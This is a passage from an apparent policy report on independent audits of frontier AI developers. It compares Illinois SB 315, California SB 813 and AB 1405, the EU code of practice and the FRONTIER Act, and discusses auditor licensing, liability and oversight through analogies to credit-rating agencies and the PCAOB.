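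Publishing the weights has advantages that the formula leaves out. Outside researchers can study the model without asking permission and may find flaws sooner. Customers with their own copy can keep working if the developer withdraws its hosted service, which security teams using Mythos 5 could not do.

The danger also depends on what people can already download. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, among other models, could reproduce Fable 5's results. Its predecessor Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open model. If K2.7's weights are public too, switching off Fable 5 couldn't have taken that ability away from anyone. For the same reason, publishing another model with only that ability would add little risk.

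A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first host the model for several months. The developer could still withdraw the model while users and testers found the more common flaws, and the regulator could wait to impose its strictest evidence requirements until the developer was ready to publish.

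## What do laws and agreements require of audits and their reports?

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic invited it, and most outside evaluators of frontier AI still depend on an invitation. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, but the law doesn't define that phrase or state how certain the auditor must be.

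### Who must hire an auditor

The Illinois law is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315. The state's House passed the Senate's text by 110 votes to none in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires independent audits. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers can therefore decide whether to have one.

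On 9 September, California's governor signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 has the state designate expert "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 requires auditors to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Policy analyst Justine Gluck sees the two laws as groundwork for later audit requirements (quoted in MLex, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationally. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, says that the bill's duties vary with the developer's size and that it sets a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill could therefore displace Illinois's audit requirement. Illinois law partly provides for this by letting a developer comply through a federal law that the state has designated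 as having equivalent audits and incident reporting.

The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. Because the pledge allows either, a developer could keep it by working with an evaluator who never gives a formal opinion.

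The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent evaluators for their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Who may audit | Criteria | What the report must contain | Who sees it | After a bad finding |
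|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Section 10 of the Act, which includes the developer's own framework | Whether the developer substantially complied, material deviations, internal controls, methods, conflicts of interest | The state and the public, with redactions | No automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue over the breach itself |
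| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek designation; developers can ignore the scheme | Organisations that the state designates | Methods that the organisation proposes when it applies | No set contents for audits; the organisation reports yearly on its methods and funding | The state agency and the legislature see the yearly report | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | From 2029, auditors who check AI controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors | The relevant state law, using recognised industry standards where they exist | Scope, results, remedies, limitations, a signed statement | The audited company | The auditor suggests remedies where appropriate |
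| New York RAISE Act | No audit requirement | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Qualified independent evaluators, for those who sign the code | The developer's assessment of severe risks | Evaluation results, not an audit opinion | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Frontier developers, with duties tiered by size | Licensed verifiers, according to an unsigned summary, PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* | A national standard | The sponsors' summary does not specify this | The sponsors' summary does not specify this | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
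| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | "Safety practices", in NPR's account | None that NPR mentions | None that NPR mentions | No legal penalty |

None of the three state laws about auditing specifies whether auditors must provide reasonable or limited assurance. AB 1405 comes closest to prescribing a form of opinion. An accountant who covers the required subject matter and follows the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) meets its reporting rules, and those standards govern how to word an opinion and when to modify it. For other auditors, AB 1405 lists what the report must contain but doesn't prescribe its wording. Illinois law prescribes the question that the auditor must answer but not the form of the answer.

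### What the Illinois audit covers

The audit criteria come from section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but DLA Piper (2026) is right to limit the audit to section 10. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are elsewhere in the Act. An auditor would have to check them only where the developer's framework includes them.

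The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, theft of model weights and risks from internal use. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so the audit mostly reviews compliance rather than adequacy.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an audit of "the requirements of this Section" includes that ban, the auditor has to consider whether the developer's public claim that "the risk is low" was misleading. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the weapons risk, which it corrected in August after finding the missing classifiers, would have been hard to judge. An auditor might have decided that the rating was wrong but that Anthropic had complied. A clean Illinois report will therefore not establish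 that the developer's public statements were true.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. This is a large improvement on negotiated access. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. The AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power, and called for laws that require evaluations and set how extensive they should be. Illinois requires an annual audit, which doesn't have to fit into the last days before a release, but leaves its extent mostly to the auditor and the developer.

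The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may make the same redactions when they ask for access. The Act therefore doesn't guarantee the full report to anyone outside the developer, including the officials who enforce the law.

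A bad finding carries no penalty of its own. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a failure to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. How customers and insurers react to the report could easily matter more to the developer than the fine.

### What an Illinois auditor would have to decide

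Suppose Model M's developer promises in its framework to run misuse filters on every product, and in 2028 the coding agent's filters fail for nine days, as in the earlier example. The auditor must describe any "material deviations" and state whether the developer "substantially complied". The Act defines neither phrase, and the IAASB rejects "substantial compliance" as imprecise. The auditor could reasonably find that the failure was a material deviation and that the developer substantially complied overall.

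One solution is to put the conclusion in ordinary audit language and then connect it to the Act:

> "In our opinion, except for the nine-day failure of the coding agent's filters, the developer complied, in all material respects, with section 10 of the Act from 1 January to 31 December 2028. On this basis, we describe the developer as having substantially complied."

This wording gives reasonable assurance. Another auditor might do less work and give only limited assurance. The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but American accountants usually use "generally accepted auditing standards" for audits of financial statements and have separate attestation standards for other claims. Until the state issues guidance, either kind of report might satisfy the law, and readers comparing two developers could mistake a difference in the auditors'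 work for a difference in safety.

The auditor would also have to choose the period the report covers, because the Act requires an annual audit but doesn't specify which months to cover or when the auditor must finish. The duty to comply with a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that week would have almost no record of compliance under the Act to examine. It would make more sense to hire the auditor early and date the report after the end of the year.

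The auditor also has to choose which deviations count as material. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An auditor could treat a deviation as material if it noticeably raised the chance of such an incident. On that basis, running a coding agent that can write attack code without filters for nine days would be material, and publishing a model report two days late would probably not be. But section 10 also requires disclosures, and a missing report could be material to readers even if it had no effect on risk.

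If the coding agent's logs are missing, the auditor can't tell whether the developer complied. The Act doesn't mention this situation. An auditor following normal standards would qualify or disclaim the opinion, and could argue that the Act's reference to auditing standards permits this. California's AB 1405 is clearer because it requires the report to describe matters the auditor didn't assess and material gaps in evidence or access.

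The two states' rules could also conflict over records. Illinois lets a developer stop the auditor from taking notes or keeping copies, while AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents needed to support their results for ten years. An auditor who had to satisfy both could ask the developer to store sealed copies that neither side could alter. If the developer wouldn't agree, the auditor should probably refuse to sign.

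Finally, the auditor must judge its own independence. Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, and bars an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. It isn't clear that a shared investment like the one Anthropic and Accenture have announced would count as such an interest. AB 1405 covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, and it forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. It stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only during the audit. An earlier version would have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards.

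Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act. Unlike the Illinois Act, the European rules specify which conclusions an auditor can reach and define a materiality threshold. Illinois could add both in guidance without changing what the audit covers.

### Verification organisations with a government licence

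Illinois regulates the developer and sets few rules on who qualifies as an auditor. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, favours a model based on licensing auditors. Under this model, which Scholl describes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, such as a maximum level of harm, and licenses independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that opt in must get a certificate from a licensed organisation, and in return they receive partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit. A verification organisation that fails to ensure the outcomes can lose its licence.

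Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Anthropic's Jack Clark described a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl writes that in Fathom's version the only real sanction is to stop certifying the developer, which would also end the organisation's income from that developer.

The model's advantage is that specialists can change their tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. Freedman also hopes to "insulate the facts" about a system from political decisions about what to do with it, much as an auditor's opinion is separate from a regulator's permission. Scholl doubts this separation would last, and points out that vaccines are a political issue despite good evidence about them.

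The certificate is valuable to a developer because it protects against lawsuits. If a hospital sued for $200 million over harm from Model M, a developer without a certificate would have to defend its safeguards on their merits. A certificate might let the developer avoid part of the claim even if the verification organisation had missed an obvious fault, and the hospital would then bear some of the cost of the bad audit.

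California has adopted much less than this. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. An earlier draft would have created a state commission for AI standards, but the final law has no commission and gives certified developers no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the scheme's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the hospital's lawsuit, the court could count the audit in the developer's favour and still hold the developer liable.

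### The lesson from the credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid government-approved credit-rating agencies to rate the packages. Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and never threatened a firm's survival. He expects verification organisations to behave the same way, offering the minimum the government allows as quickly and cheaply as possible.

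Buyers might not correct this, since most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. They might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, whereas someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because they could lose the building.

Proponents answer that the government sets the standards and a lax organisation can lose its licence. That would work for frequent harms, but much less well for rare disasters. If a strict organisation certifies systems with a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax one certifies systems with a 1% chance, the strict organisation has a 99% chance of a clean record over ten years and the lax one has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). A government that waited for bad outcomes before acting would usually renew both licences, even though the lax organisation had allowed ten times the risk.

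Scholl also considers assigning auditors at random, which reformers discussed for the rating agencies. This would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. A government could keep some of that competition by giving more assignments to organisations that find more planted flaws, so that they compete to detect problems rather than to please developers.

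Illinois has the same weakness, and it has no licensing. The developer picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. The law bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still worry about losing next year's contract.

### Who could sue over a wrong opinion

A developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract. If Model M's auditor carelessly missed the nine-day failure, and customers left when they learned of it, the developer might try to recover its losses from the auditor. Auditors usually limit such claims in the contract.

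An insurer or investor who relied on the report has a harder case. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, because the auditor could have owed unlimited sums to an unlimited number of readers. The lender could still sue for fraud. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court let people sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor had specifically intended to influence them. An insurer that the report names as an intended user would therefore have a better claim than one that found the report on the developer's website. An Illinois statute sets a similar limit, but it protects licensed accountants and might not cover a safety nonprofit doing the same audit.

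People harmed by a product have sometimes sued the organisation that endorsed it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. She said she had relied on the seal. Someone injured by a weapon that an attacker built with Model M would probably never have seen the audit report, and so would need a different legal argument.

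The Illinois Act doesn't settle any of this. It gives private citizens no new right to sue over violations, but it preserves existing remedies and grants auditors no immunity.

Damages could far exceed an auditor's fee. An audit at AAL-2 might cost about $1 million. If the auditor had a one in 1,000 chance of owing $1 billion, the expected loss would equal the fee. A sensible auditor would name only a few intended users, cap its liability and sign only what the records support. It might accept "the filters ran on every request" and refuse "catastrophic risk is low". This caution is partly useful, because the broader claim lacks suitable criteria. But fear of lawsuits could also fill reports with standard caveats, and a small nonprofit auditor that lost a lawsuit couldn't pay $1 billion.

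Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. They add that these should not leave a liability gap, where a victim might have nobody to sue because both the developer and the auditor are protected. A workable compromise might protect auditors from claims over honest misjudgements but not over skipped tests or concealed findings, and require them to carry insurance.

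### Who would check the auditors

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The board also writes auditing standards, which a government agency must approve. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the standards it sets. A separate accreditation programme would offer several tiers and specialties, so that a firm qualified to check security controls wouldn't automatically qualify to test for deception.

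Inspections would help with the problem of rare disasters, because an inspector can check an auditor's work without waiting for a disaster. The inspector could reopen a sample of Model M's audit files, repeat some of the tests and ask why the auditor had treated an outage as immaterial. The body could also give auditors models with planted flaws and publish how many of the flaws each auditor found.

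California will have parts of such a body. Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The state sends complaints about accountants to the board that licenses them. Under SB 813, the state must write procedures for suspending verification organisations for reasons including conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Neither law provides for routine inspections of finished audits, so the state will depend heavily on complaints. The auditor's own staff and the developer are best placed to complain. AB 1405 protects the staff from retaliation, but the developer has little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient.

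An oversight body would need the power to close a bad auditor and the willingness to use it. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. AI could have too few auditors from the start. If only four organisations could audit a frontier developer, removing one would leave the other three to take on its clients, perhaps in the middle of an audit year. The body would also have to recruit inspectors from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the developers or the auditors they would be inspecting.
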